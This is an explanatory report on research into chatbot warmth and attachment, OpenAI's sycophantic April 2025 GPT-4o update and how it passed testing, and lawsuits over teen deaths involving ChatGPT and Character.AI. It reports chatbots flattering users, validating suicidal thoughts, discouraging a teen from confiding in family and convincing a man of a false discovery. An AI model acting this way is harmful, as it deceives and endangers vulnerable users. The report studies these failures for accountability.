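Scott-Sharoni suggests that people consider machines more objective than humans, so an agent that sounds human loses some authority. Georgia Tech's announcement gives no sample sizes, and the quiz result is a correlation. But Cheng and colleagues also found that a warm style made no detectable difference to how much a reply changed people's judgement. Someone who predicted in 2020 that people would like a humanlike machine and therefore obey it would have been wrong about the obedience.

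### Four weeks instead of one conversation

All of these experiments, like those of the 1990s, lasted minutes. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test over a longer period. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to a version of Meta's Llama model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They had found a pattern in the model's internal activity that produced replies aimed at forming a relationship, with humour, simulated emotion and claims about its own life. By adding or subtracting this pattern in measured amounts, they created five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. Participants discussed either personal matters or British politics.

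In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to four points, because people tired of the warm versions and grew to like the cold ones more. People never found the warm versions more helpful than the cold ones.

Attachment grew as the novelty wore off. When asked each week how sad they felt when conversations ended, people using the warm versions scored six points higher, and their sadness rose faster over the month. These users also became more interested in future AI companionship, again by about six points. A separate group of 1,506 people had only one conversation, and a month later the model's warmth had made no detectable difference to their interest. A one-session test would therefore have overestimated how much people would go on enjoying the warm model and missed their growing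 interest in AI companionship.

This study is the closest modern counterpart to the month with Laura, the exercise adviser, and the results broadly agree. At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, and 44% did. Their odds of doing so were about twice those of people who had had a single conversation. But the warm versions did not reliably get more goodbyes than the cold ones, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version. Moderate warmth produced the most attachment, and the median model released in 2025 was already fairly close to that level.

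Kirk and colleagues also tested part of the sceptic's argument about adaptation by letting some versions of the model remember earlier conversations. Participants clearly noticed, but memory made little difference to how much they liked or missed the model. Memory is only one form of adaptation, and the trial did not test whether flattery grows stronger when a model learns which flattery works.

The month of conversations neither improved nor measurably harmed people's mental health or social life. The estimates were precise enough that the model's warmth is unlikely to have had an average effect larger than 0.1 standard deviations. People who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, a difference of 0.06 standard deviations.

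An average can hide rare and serious harm. A trial of 2,028 people would include about three cases of heightened attachment at the rate OpenAI estimated among its users, far too few to learn anything from. Kirk and colleagues looked for a milder problem, wanting the model more while liking it less, and found that pattern in 23% of participants. That figure means little by itself because some people's ratings would fit the pattern by chance. The comparison between groups is more informative. One additional person showed the pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if they also discussed personal matters.

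Smaller trials have found less cause for concern. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming. In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, 52 people felt no more dependent on chatbots after repeated friendly conversations than after keeping a journal. Trials of this size could easily miss effects as small as the ones Kirk and colleagues found, but they are evidence against the idea that most people who try companions quickly become dependent on them.

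Only observational studies cover longer periods. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed Character.AI users for about a year and found a link between sustained companionship and lower wellbeing, apparently because those users spent less time with other people. Only 439 of the 1,182 participants answered the second survey. The paper corrects for this dropout statistically, but the correction doesn't rule out that people whose lives were going badly both used the chatbot more and saw less of their friends.

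Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions*, interviewed nine people who had gone through what they call delusional "spirals" with chatbots. One said the chatbot was "planting seeds of grandiosity". Some had rejected the concerns of their families, so it did not help that other people had noticed and objected. This differs from Du and colleagues' worry, which was that a chatbot's flattery has no witnesses. The researchers recruited from a community for people with such experiences, so the interviews cannot show how often this happens.

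### Teenagers

There appears to be no published trial in which teenagers talked to a relationship-seeking chatbot for weeks. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* shows that most of the evidence of harm to young users comes from surveys and online forums.

The closest experiment is *I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025), which showed 284 American children aged 11 to 15, and their parents, two conversations about classmates ignoring a pupil's ideas. In one, the chatbot said it cared and would always be there to listen. In the other, it gave similar advice but pointed out that AI has no feelings.

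Among those who expressed a preference or liked both equally, 67% of the children preferred the caring chatbot and 14% the plain one. Their parents favored the caring one less strongly, by 53% to 29%. The children felt emotionally closer to the caring chatbot (3.6 on a five-point scale, against 2.8) and trusted it somewhat more. Kim and colleagues' claim that both chatbots seemed equally helpful is doubtful, because the average helpfulness ratings differed by more than the trust ratings did.

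Children who preferred the caring chatbot reported more stress and anxiety than those who preferred the plain one, and their parents reported worse family relationships. The differences were about half a standard deviation. This agrees with the Replika studies, in which loneliness or illness often came before attachment, and with Xie and Pentina's warning about teenagers. But the children only read about somebody else's conversation, so the experiment cannot show whether they would grow attached to the caring chatbot or see less of their friends.

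### Enough to act on?

Most of these results came after the April 2025 update and long after Character.AI's launch. A developer at the time could have known the older findings but not whether they still held. Testing them in a single conversation would have been cheap. Sun and Wang recruited 250 people at $1.50 each, or about $375 before fees. Measuring attachment takes at least a month and a much larger sample. Ordinary trials are too small to detect rare harms, so a company would probably have to monitor its own users for those.

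The table separates the direction of each effect from its size and duration. Size and duration matter more for a decision about releasing a model, because the direction alone could equally be a reason to add flattery, which is how Nass interpreted it.

| Older prediction | Result with language models | Did the direction hold? | Size and duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| People like a machine that flatters them | They rated flattering replies higher and preferred agreeable chatbots | Held | Quality ratings 9% to 15% higher after one session |
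| Flattery works even when people know it comes from a machine | Telling people that AI had written the reply gave no visible protection | Held | One session |
| People trust a flattering machine at least as much as a blunt one | Trust rose in the study by Cheng and colleagues, but fell for the warm chatbot tested by Sun and Wang | Mixed | Up to 9% higher after one session |
| Flattery makes people overconfident and less willing to change course | They felt more in the right and rated themselves further above average | Held | About one point in seven in live chat; persistence unknown |
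| People return to a machine that flatters them | They said they would | Held for intentions | 13% higher; actual return untested |
| People do more for a machine they like | They liked the humanlike agent more but followed it less | Failed for a humanlike manner; favours untested | Sample sizes unpublished |
| Adapting to the user strengthens flattery | Memory of earlier chats made little difference to attachment | Largely untested | Four weeks, memory only |
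| A friendly manner creates attachment | Sadness at the end of conversations grew over the month | Held | About 6 points in 100 after four weeks |
| Companions make users feel better | Kirk and colleagues found no lasting benefit | Failed on average | Close to zero after four weeks; lonely users may differ |
| Teenagers will turn to chatbots instead of friends | Children with worse relationships preferred the caring chatbot | Untested | Unknown |

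## What did OpenAI know before the April 2025 update, and why did it release it?

OpenAI had reason to worry about emotional dependence on chatbots almost five years before the April update, because its customers included the makers of a companion chatbot.

### The Replika debate

In 2020, two years before ChatGPT, outside developers could build products on OpenAI's language model. One was Replika, whose use boomed during the pandemic. Artem Rodichev, then its head of AI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that many users fell in love with their companions. OpenAI's safety and policy researchers began to look at the app more closely.

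Steven Adler, who worked on that research, recalled that when Replika started charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety and suicidal tendencies. OpenAI staff had noticed the problem well before Laestadius and colleagues published the main academic paper on it, an analysis of similar posts, in December 2022.

Gretchen Krueger was alarmed that vulnerable people trusted a model that nobody had trained to provide therapy. The disturbing answers in her tests set off a debate in memos and on Slack. Krueger and others thought letting Replika use the technology was risky. Their opponents argued that adults should be free to do what they wanted.

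The argument from freedom had some force, since many Replika users said the app helped them. It was weaker for people in crisis and did not apply to teenagers.

OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for "adult content". It isn't clear how much Krueger's argument contributed to either decision. The ban covered sexual content, so a developer could still have built a nonsexual companion that encouraged lonely people to depend on it.

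The debate shows that Krueger's later claim that "it was foreseen" is right about dependence and about dangerous answers to vulnerable people. It is not evidence that anyone at OpenAI had predicted a sudden increase in flattery after an update.

OpenAI later referred in court to "unforeseeable use", but the debate also makes it hard to believe that its staff could not have imagined such use, since an employee had asked the model about suicide years earlier. Later staff may not have known what some earlier employees did, however. Nick Turley, who oversaw the April 2025 update, joined in the summer of 2022, after the Replika debate had ended, and OpenAI hired thousands of people after ChatGPT's success.

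Manipulation came up again in 2023, when the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, which used OpenAI's technology, told a *New York Times* columnist that it loved him. OpenAI staff discussed how a "misaligned" model, one that does not behave as its makers intend, might manipulate people. That was closer to the traditional concerns of AI safety than to Krueger's worry about lonely users.

### Emotional reliance and a rule against flattery

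OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and described the model's safety testing that August in its *GPT‑4o System Card*. More than 100 outside testers, known as red teamers, had looked for ways the model could cause harm. The dangers they listed included "anthropomorphism risks", which arise when people treat a machine as human.

One user in these early tests told the voice version, "This is our last day together." According to Quartz, OpenAI wrote that such cases seemed benign but called for continued investigation. OpenAI called the risk "emotional reliance". AllSides' *This is our last day together* (2024) quotes OpenAI as also writing that a model that completes tasks and remembers details about its user creates "both a compelling product experience and the potential for over-reliance and dependence".

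OpenAI therefore knew that a feature it wanted for commercial reasons could also make people dependent. It responded only with more research, in the MIT study of users' well-being. Emotional reliance was not one of the four severe risks, such as cyberattacks, that OpenAI scored before release. A score above "medium" on any of those four would have ruled out deployment.

On 12 February 2025, OpenAI added a written rule on sycophancy in a new edition of its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"* reports that the chatbot was supposed to act as a "firm sounding board" and not as a sponge that hands out praise. eWeek's *ChatGPT’s Flattery Problem* recounts that members of the model behaviour team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told The Verge that month that they wanted to get rid of "empty praise".

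OpenAI had also begun gathering difficult prompts to test how well its models followed each principle in the Model Spec, according to *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), its announcement of the new edition. Early results were better than those of its best model from the previous May, and the company published the prompts.

Ten weeks before the update, OpenAI had a rule against flattery and a team that wanted to enforce it, and had begun writing a test. Yet it later admitted that none of the evaluations it used to approve new versions tracked sycophancy. Either the new prompts tested the rule poorly, or the people who approved releases did not rely on them, a problem that more reading in psychology would not have fixed.

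### How the update passed its tests

The April update was the latest in a series. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than a year. For each one, it trained the model on example answers and then used reinforcement learning with several reward signals, which scored answers on criteria such as correctness, safety and whether users liked them.

The relative weights of these signals matter a great deal. In a simplified version with two signals, the total reward is

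total = w × primary signal + (1 − w) × user feedback

Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, and user feedback scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the primary signal has a weight of 0.8 and user feedback has a weight of 0.2, the honest answer wins by 0.4 points. If the weights change to 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer wins by 0.2. These numbers are invented, but they show how a developer can make a model more flattering by changing the weights, without changing what either signal rewards.

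In the April update, OpenAI added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI's first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

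Training may not have been the only cause. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, said the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. A system message contains standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first words. OpenAI's first emergency fix was to change these instructions, which it said quickly reduced much of the problem.

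OpenAI had probably trained on users' approval before it used the thumbs-up ratings. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, was surprised that it seemed not to have trained on the ratings themselves earlier, since it had collected them for years. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI showed users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to GPT-4o on their choices. If so, the April update probably strengthened an existing tendency toward sycophancy.

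Engineers made many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. They then ran an A/B test, which compares the behaviour of users given a new version with that of other users. A version known internally as HH clearly won.

| Check | What it looked at | Result for HH |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat and personality, on prepared questions | Generally good |
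| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users; also answers about suicide and health | Among the highest-scoring candidates |
| A/B test | Thumbs-up ratings, choices between answers, usage | Users preferred it and were more likely to return daily |
| Hands-on testing | The judgement of experienced model designers | It "felt" slightly off |

Only the hands-on testing, which OpenAI called a "vibe check", produced a warning. The tests that could block a release were mostly designed on the assumption that the danger came from the user. That assumption is sensible when someone asks for help with a weapon, but tests based on it are poorly suited to detecting whether an ordinary user will come to believe he is a genius.

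OpenAI's monitoring of actual conversations had a similar gap. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of psychological distress.

The A/B test was also a weak check, because OpenAI had trained HH partly on users' approval and then used their approval to judge whether the training had worked. Either a more helpful model or a more flattering one would have won that test.

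The research on flattery could have helped here. In a 1997 study, players of a guessing game warmed to praise they knew was empty. Someone who remembered that finding would have seen that HH's popularity didn't address the testers' concern and might have resulted from the same problem.

### Had anyone called it sycophancy?

OpenAI and the *New York Times* disagree about how clear the warning was. In its post-mortem, published a week after the release, OpenAI wrote that it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" but that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" during hands-on testing. Some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

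Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a more specific warning. A member of the model behaviour team told them that HH seemed too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

If OpenAI's account is right, the main failure was in the third of the four conditions, that knowledge has to reach the people who decide. The managers heard that something felt wrong, but not what it was or why it mattered. A psychologist or a good test could have turned that discomfort into a specific objection, that people liked the model because it told them what they wanted to hear.

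If the employees' account is right, the testers had already identified the problem. Another expert could have added authority or evidence, but the failure would lie mostly in the fourth condition, because managers had the relevant warning and released the update anyway.

Both accounts have weaknesses. OpenAI had an interest in describing the warning as vague. The employees spoke months later, after the testers had been proven right, and hindsight may have made them remember the warning as clearer than it was. The Slack channel is better evidence than anyone's memory because its messages would have dates. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed sycophancy in the channel but did not use the word in its formal feedback.

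The accounts agree on the decision itself. OpenAI says it considered whether to withhold an update with good test results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", and launched it because of the positive signals from users. By the company's own account, then, the people who made the decision knew that their testers had reservations.

HH had done better on several sets of measurements, and OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance. The managers who made that choice may have thought they were weighing that improvement against a few colleagues' dislike of HH's style.

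OpenAI also believed in learning from releases. "Iteratively deploy models" is the first goal that OpenAI (2025) lists in the Model Spec. The April release partly supports this policy, because users noticed within two days what the evaluations had missed. But most of the users who noticed were laughing at the chatbot. When one of them asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea "has potential". Users who believe the praise have no reason to complain, so a company that waits for complaints will hear from them last.

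Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that HH also did better on retention, meaning that users were more likely to return to it daily. By April the product team treated retention as an important measure. OpenAI's post-mortem lists "usage patterns" among the things its A/B tests track but doesn't mention retention specifically. Nothing published so far shows how much weight managers gave to retention relative to users' ratings.

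### What the rollback left in place

By the Sunday after the release, OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH, and that night it changed the system message. The full rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours.

OpenAI restored the March version, called GG, which Altman also considered too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because it did not want to lose its gains in maths, science and coding.

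*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says instead that OpenAI went back to a version from November 2024. OpenAI's own statements say only that users returned to an earlier version with "more balanced" behaviour. The March date reported by Hill and Valentino-DeVries is more likely, since they interviewed more than 40 current and former employees and gave the version's internal name. If the November date were correct, the rollback would have removed more of the problem.

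Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, said that criticism from a chatbot can feel like a personal attack, and admitted that an AI-generated profile of himself had upset him. The Decoder quotes him as saying that once developers have trained a model to be sycophantic, "it stays that way", and that maintaining a separate, blunter model was too expensive. His remarks suggest that some developers saw flattery as a way to spare users' feelings, though he was not describing the decision about HH.

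GPT-4o remained available much longer than HH, the version released in the April update. OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o in August 2025, restored it for paying subscribers after users protested, and withdrew it on 13 February 2026. By then, according to the *Wall Street Journal* report, officials had said in internal meetings that they found its potential for harm difficult to contain. One user, Brandon Estrella, credited the model with talking him out of a suicide attempt. Preventing the April update would have spared people four days of HH, but they would still have had GG, the version available before and after it.

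### Adam Raine

Adam Raine, who was 16, died on 11 April 2025, according to his family's lawyers and Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Altman Sued Over ChatGPT’s Role in Teen’s Suicide* (2025). OpenAI released HH two weeks later, so stopping the release could not have saved him.

Matthew Raine (2025) told a US Senate subcommittee in *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* that his son Adam loved basketball and books, played pranks on his friends and had been thinking about a career in medicine. Adam signed up for ChatGPT in 2024 for help with schoolwork, and his parents thought of it as a study tool. They found the conversations about a week after he died.

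According to his father, Adam began confiding in the chatbot about anxiety, and over several months it became his closest companion. When Adam said he was close only to the chatbot and his brother, it replied that his brother knew only the side of him he chose to show, while it had seen everything and was still his friend. His family says the chatbot validated his darkest thoughts and discouraged him from letting them know. They also allege that it gave him information that helped him end his life.

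OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI said in a court filing that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he told it he had experienced recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. The company also argues that its terms prohibited users from asking for advice about self-harm. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI expressed sympathy to the family and wrote that their complaint quoted "selective portions" of the chats.

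Matthew Raine testified that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did. That count presumably includes messages urging Adam to get help, so it does not show how often the chatbot encouraged him. OpenAI's count of 100 referrals does not show that the chatbot acted safely between them. If Adam was suicidal before he used ChatGPT, the cause of his death would be harder to establish, but he would also have been the kind of user Krueger had worried about.

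The family's case concerns decisions made before the one about HH. Their complaint alleges that Altman brought forward GPT-4o's 2024 launch to compete with Google, which "made proper safety testing impossible" (Los Angeles Times, 2025). *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), their lawyers' summary of the amended complaint, also alleges that OpenAI weakened its instructions on self-harm twice. Until May 2024, the chatbot was supposed to refuse such conversations. New instructions then told it not to change the subject or end the conversation, but still not to encourage self-harm. According to the lawyers, the February 2025 edition of the Model Spec replaced that prohibition with an instruction to "take care in risky situations".

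The lawyers say OpenAI made both changes to increase engagement. The May 2024 change has a more innocent explanation. Answering a suicidal teenager with "I can't answer that" may leave him feeling more alone, and staying in the conversation could be better if the chatbot handles it well. The February change is harder to defend if the lawyers describe it correctly. It appeared in the same document as the rule against flattery, so OpenAI was asking the chatbot to be franker about people's ideas while, according to the lawyers, relaxing its rules on suicide.

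Adam's use rose steeply after February. The lawyers count a few dozen chats a day in January, 1.6% of them containing self-harm language, and 300 a day in April, with 17%. Chats containing self-harm language therefore rose from about one a day at most to about 50. This does not prove that the new instructions caused the increase, because his condition could have been getting worse for other reasons. But a company could notice a user who mentioned self-harm 50 times a day without a theory of attachment, as long as it counted such chats and had someone whose job was to respond.

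No court has decided these claims. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that a California court agreed in February 2026 to coordinate twelve cases against OpenAI that allege, among other things, that ChatGPT has a "sycophantic design".

### What would a blocking test have changed?

A sycophancy test that models had to pass before release would probably have stopped HH. Anthropic had published one way of measuring sycophancy in 2022, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI was already working on its own evaluations when it released the update. OpenAI mainly needed to finish them sooner and block the launch of any model that failed.

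Such a test would not have needed many conversations. If GG flattered people in 10% of test conversations and HH in 20%, about 200 conversations with each version would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. These rates are hypothetical, and HH may have flattered people more often than that, since users noticed the change almost at once.

The choice of threshold would have mattered more than the number of conversations. If OpenAI had required only that each version be at most slightly worse than the last, flattery could have risen unnoticed. Five updates that each added three percentage points would raise a model's rate of flattery from 10% to 25%, and every update would pass. A fixed limit might have stopped GG as well, but OpenAI would have had to set it in advance and accept losing or delaying GG's gains in maths and coding.

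The test would also have had to cover the right subjects. In 2026 Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of conversations in which people asked its chatbot Claude for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, according to a passage quoted by Willison. A model could therefore pass on its average score and still flatter people who talked about spirituality or relationships. A clinician could have helped by telling engineers which conversations were dangerous.

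After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when A/B test results were good. Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake had been trusting the evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks. A formal test would have been harder to overrule, though not impossible, because managers would have had to break their own rule instead of merely disagreeing with a colleague's impression.

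The test would have helped people in long conversations much less. OpenAI has acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can "degrade" as a conversation goes on, so a model might pass a test of short exchanges and still fail after weeks of use. Adler later studied the case of Allan Brooks, a Canadian businessman whom ChatGPT convinced over 300 hours that he had made a world-changing mathematical discovery. Adler told Nolan (2025, *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*) that OpenAI had automatic text-sorting programs, called classifiers, that could detect that the chatbot was "over-validating" Brooks. The company had not connected them to the rest of its safety system. Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support staff, who sent mostly generic replies.

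Even a strict test in March would have come late for Adam Raine. If OpenAI had blocked GG, which it apparently released on 27 March, he would have spent his last 15 days talking to an older version with the same instructions on self-harm. Stronger self-harm rules and monitoring of whole conversations, with a person ready to step in, would have had a better chance of helping him. OpenAI would have needed them in place by the winter.

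## What did Character.AI, Google and Meta know about the risk to teenagers?

Before founding Character.AI, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas built a humanlike chatbot at Google, which refused to release it. The best evidence of what they knew about the dangers when they started the company is what they heard at Google.

Much of the public record comes from Megan Garcia's lawsuit over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) summarised her allegations when it ruled on whether the case could proceed. At that stage a court must assume the allegations are true, and no trial has tested them since.

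### The app and Sewell Setzer III

Character.AI's users talk to "characters", which may be fictional people, celebrities or figures that users invent by typing a name and description. According to Garcia, the characters wrote "Uhm", stuttered as if nervous, and showed the dots that appear when a person is typing a message. Many insisted they were real people.

Character.AI's app was rated for ages 12 and over until August 2024. The Kentucky Attorney General alleges that it also had no parental controls and no effective way to keep out children under 13. Its active users spend an average of two hours a day talking to the chatbots, according to CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy*. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial talked to their chatbots for no more than ten minutes.

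Sewell was 14 when he began using Character.AI on 14 April 2023. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, but also to characters presented as a teacher and a licensed therapist. Some of these conversations were romantic or sexual. One character asked him to stay faithful to it. He wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without this character, and that when they were apart, both of them "get really depressed and go crazy".

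That entry closely resembles what Laestadius and colleagues had found among Replika users four months before Sewell started using Character.AI. Those users felt unable to leave because they believed the chatbot needed them. If Garcia's account is accurate, the resemblance suggests that the research on adults applied to at least one teenager.

Sewell's parents noticed that he was spending more time alone in his room, and he left his school basketball team. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and blamed social media. The diagnosis came after months of use, so it does not establish whether the illness or his attachment to the app came first.

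His parents took away his phone in late February 2024. He found it five days later and exchanged messages with the character shortly before he died. TechSpot gives the date of his death as 28 February. *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy, 2026) reports that the chatbot had encouraged him to "come home" to it. The final messages did not mention suicide, so a filter that checked each message separately would probably have missed them. The suit also complained about how the app responded when he expressed thoughts of self-harm. His messages about self-harm would have been easier to detect.

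### What the founders had heard at Google

At Google, Shazeer and De Freitas worked on LaMDA, a language model that could hold open-ended conversations. According to the complaint, they asked to release it publicly in 2021, and Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. It still encouraged them to stay and keep developing the technology. They left that November and opened Character.AI to the public almost a year later. Fortune (2025) also mentions the reported refusal and quotes a lawyer for Garcia who called the unreleased chatbot a "precursor" of Character.AI.

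Garcia's complaint quotes a warning from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models. The paper argued that people are so used to language coming from someone who means it that they will read meaning and intention into a machine's text. Its first author, Emily Bender, is a linguist at the University of Washington, and two of the others, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, had led Google's team on AI ethics. Google objected to the paper before publication, and Gebru's departure in the dispute that followed made international news. Engineers working on Google's language models very likely heard about it.

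Bender and her colleagues' argument is close to the hypothesis that people treat computers as social actors, so one of the main ideas of older HCI research had reached Google, though partly through linguistics.

In December 2021, researchers at DeepMind, which shared a parent company with Google, published a long list of risks from language models. One category was "human-computer interaction harms", which included the risk that people would trust a humanlike system too much.

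The strongest evidence about the founders is Google's paper on LaMDA from January 2022, about eight months before Character.AI opened. In it, Shazeer, De Freitas and their co-authors warned that people might attribute a personality to a chatbot, and that someone could exploit this to deceive or manipulate them. This evidence does not depend on Garcia's allegations.

They also had the example of Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who had been testing LaMDA, the founders' earlier chatbot. In June 2022 he told the *Washington Post* that he believed it was sentient. If a professional could become so convinced, a 14-year-old might too.

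But these warnings were mainly about deception and manipulation, and barely covered teenagers or falling in love. A founder could have taken them seriously and concluded that a disclaimer was enough. Character.AI did remind users that everything its characters said was made up, but the older experiments suggested that such a reminder would have little effect. Nothing made public so far shows that the founders had read those experiments or the Replika studies.

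They may also have attributed Google's refusal to caution about its image. Shazeer said after leaving Google that large companies saw too much "brand risk" in launching anything fun. Garcia (2025) cited two of his 2023 interviews in her testimony to the US Senate. His remark suggests that he saw the freedom to launch as an advantage of a start-up, but it does not prove that he knew children would be harmed.

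### What "foreseeable" means in court

In her first complaint, Garcia (2024) sued Character.AI, its founders and Google on claims including negligence, wrongful death and strict product liability, which can make a manufacturer liable for a defective product even if it wasn't careless. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to proceed.

To win her negligence claim, Garcia had to show that the defendants owed Sewell a duty of care. In Florida, a company ordinarily has no duty to prevent a person from harming himself. Her lawyers argued that Character.AI had a special relationship with him, but Conway pointed out that they had cited no authority for extending a rule about physical custody, such as a hospital's custody of a patient, to a chatbot.

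Their other argument succeeded. Under Florida law, a duty also arises when an activity creates "a generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others" and the defendant can control that risk. Conway found that the complaint contained plenty of allegations that the defendants knew of the risks, and that by releasing the app they had created a risk they could control.

To decide whether harm was foreseeable, a court asks whether the activity created a broad "zone of risk". Nobody needs to have predicted what would happen to a particular boy or which feature would cause it. This test is much easier to meet than the one an engineer would need for design decisions, so even if a jury had found the harm foreseeable, that would not have shown that psychological research was specific enough to prevent it. Garcia would still have had to prove that the app caused her son's death.

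Another claim, that Google aided and abetted Character.AI, required Google to have actually known about the wrongdoing. Showing that a company should have known, or that it ignored warning signs, is not enough. But plaintiffs can prove knowledge indirectly. Conway cited a case in which a bank's investigator had examined a fraudster's accounts and quickly noticed unusual activity, which could support the inference that the bank knew about the fraud.

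Garcia alleged that Google's employees had similarly studied the dangers of LaMDA. Conway ruled that, if true, this could support an inference that Google knew Character.AI was distributing a defective product. But a report on LaMDA is much weaker evidence of what Google knew about Character.AI than of what it knew about LaMDA, unless the two products shared a model or the same dangerous features.

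The complaint alleges that Google "invented and initially built" the underlying model. In Insurance Journal's *Teen's Suicide Turns Mother Against Google, AI Chatbot Startup* (2025), a Google spokesman replied that the companies were unrelated and that Google had never helped design or manage Character.AI's model. Conway noted that Character.AI's use of technology that Google had already made public would not make Google a supplier. But Google had provided cloud computing from May 2023, which helped keep the service running while Sewell was using it. In August 2024, Google agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license the start-up's model and rehire its founders. That was after Sewell's death, so the deal cannot show what Google knew beforehand.

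Character.AI's main defences concerned the law more than what it knew. It argued that the chatbot's words were speech that users have a First Amendment right to receive, and that product liability law did not cover the app because it was a service. Conway was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the words were speech. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks and the characters' human mannerisms, but not for claims about the ideas the characters expressed.

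Human-computer interaction researchers had spent years studying the effects of humanlike mannerisms, so a company could have consulted them about the features for which it might now be liable.

Garcia also claimed that the defendants had failed to warn her, and said she would have kept Sewell off the app had she known its dangers. That is easier to say after a death, but the broader point is persuasive. Even if the company had changed nothing else, a warning might have helped his parents and his therapist, who could have asked about chatbots.

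The Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), a statement by some of Garcia's lawyers, said the decision addressed the core question of whether the model was a defective product that caused foreseeable harm. Judge Conway had decided only that Garcia's allegations were plausible enough for the case to continue. The law professor Eric Goldman cautioned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this may give plaintiffs false hope.

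### Settlements and later evidence

In January 2026, the defendants agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others in New York, Colorado and Texas. In October, CNA still described the settlements with five families as preliminary.

The agreement to settle is weak evidence for or against the claims. Companies settle when they expect to lose, but also when they think the claims are wrong and want to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial. At a trial, jurors could have seen the founders' messages and Google's internal reports, and lawyers could have questioned the people who wrote them.

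In October 2026 Kentucky filed a version of its complaint without the earlier redactions. NDTV's *Character.AI Chatbots Called Users "Ugly", Encouraged Them To "Starve"* describes an email that a user sent to Character.AI's help centre in March 2025, reporting that a chatbot had become aggressive and told the user to commit suicide. If the email is genuine, a user explicitly warned the company of this danger, but this was a year after Sewell's death, and nobody has shown whether the warning reached the people who designed the product. The circumstances of the other conversations that Kentucky quotes are unclear.

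That October, 40 state attorneys general told the court handling Character.AI's bankruptcy that the company had marketed its chatbots "despite knowing" of serious safety risks, according to National Law Review's *Privacy Tip #512* (2026). This is still an allegation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), a blog's summary of the filing, the company's own records showed that people had created more than 21.6 million American accounts by March 2025, and that more than 2.1 million of those accounts gave an age under 18. If so, Character.AI knew that about one account in ten belonged to someone who said they were a minor. The true share was probably higher, since some teenagers lie about their age.

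### The end of open-ended chat for minors

In November 2025, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its characters. Duffy reports that the company, in announcing the change, acknowledged questions about how teenagers use chatbots and how they should. After Kentucky sued two months later, a spokesperson told the Lantern, a Kentucky news outlet, by email that the company had gone "much further than the law requires", according to Route Fifty's *Kentucky attorney general’s lawsuit says AI company ‘preys’ on youth* (2026).

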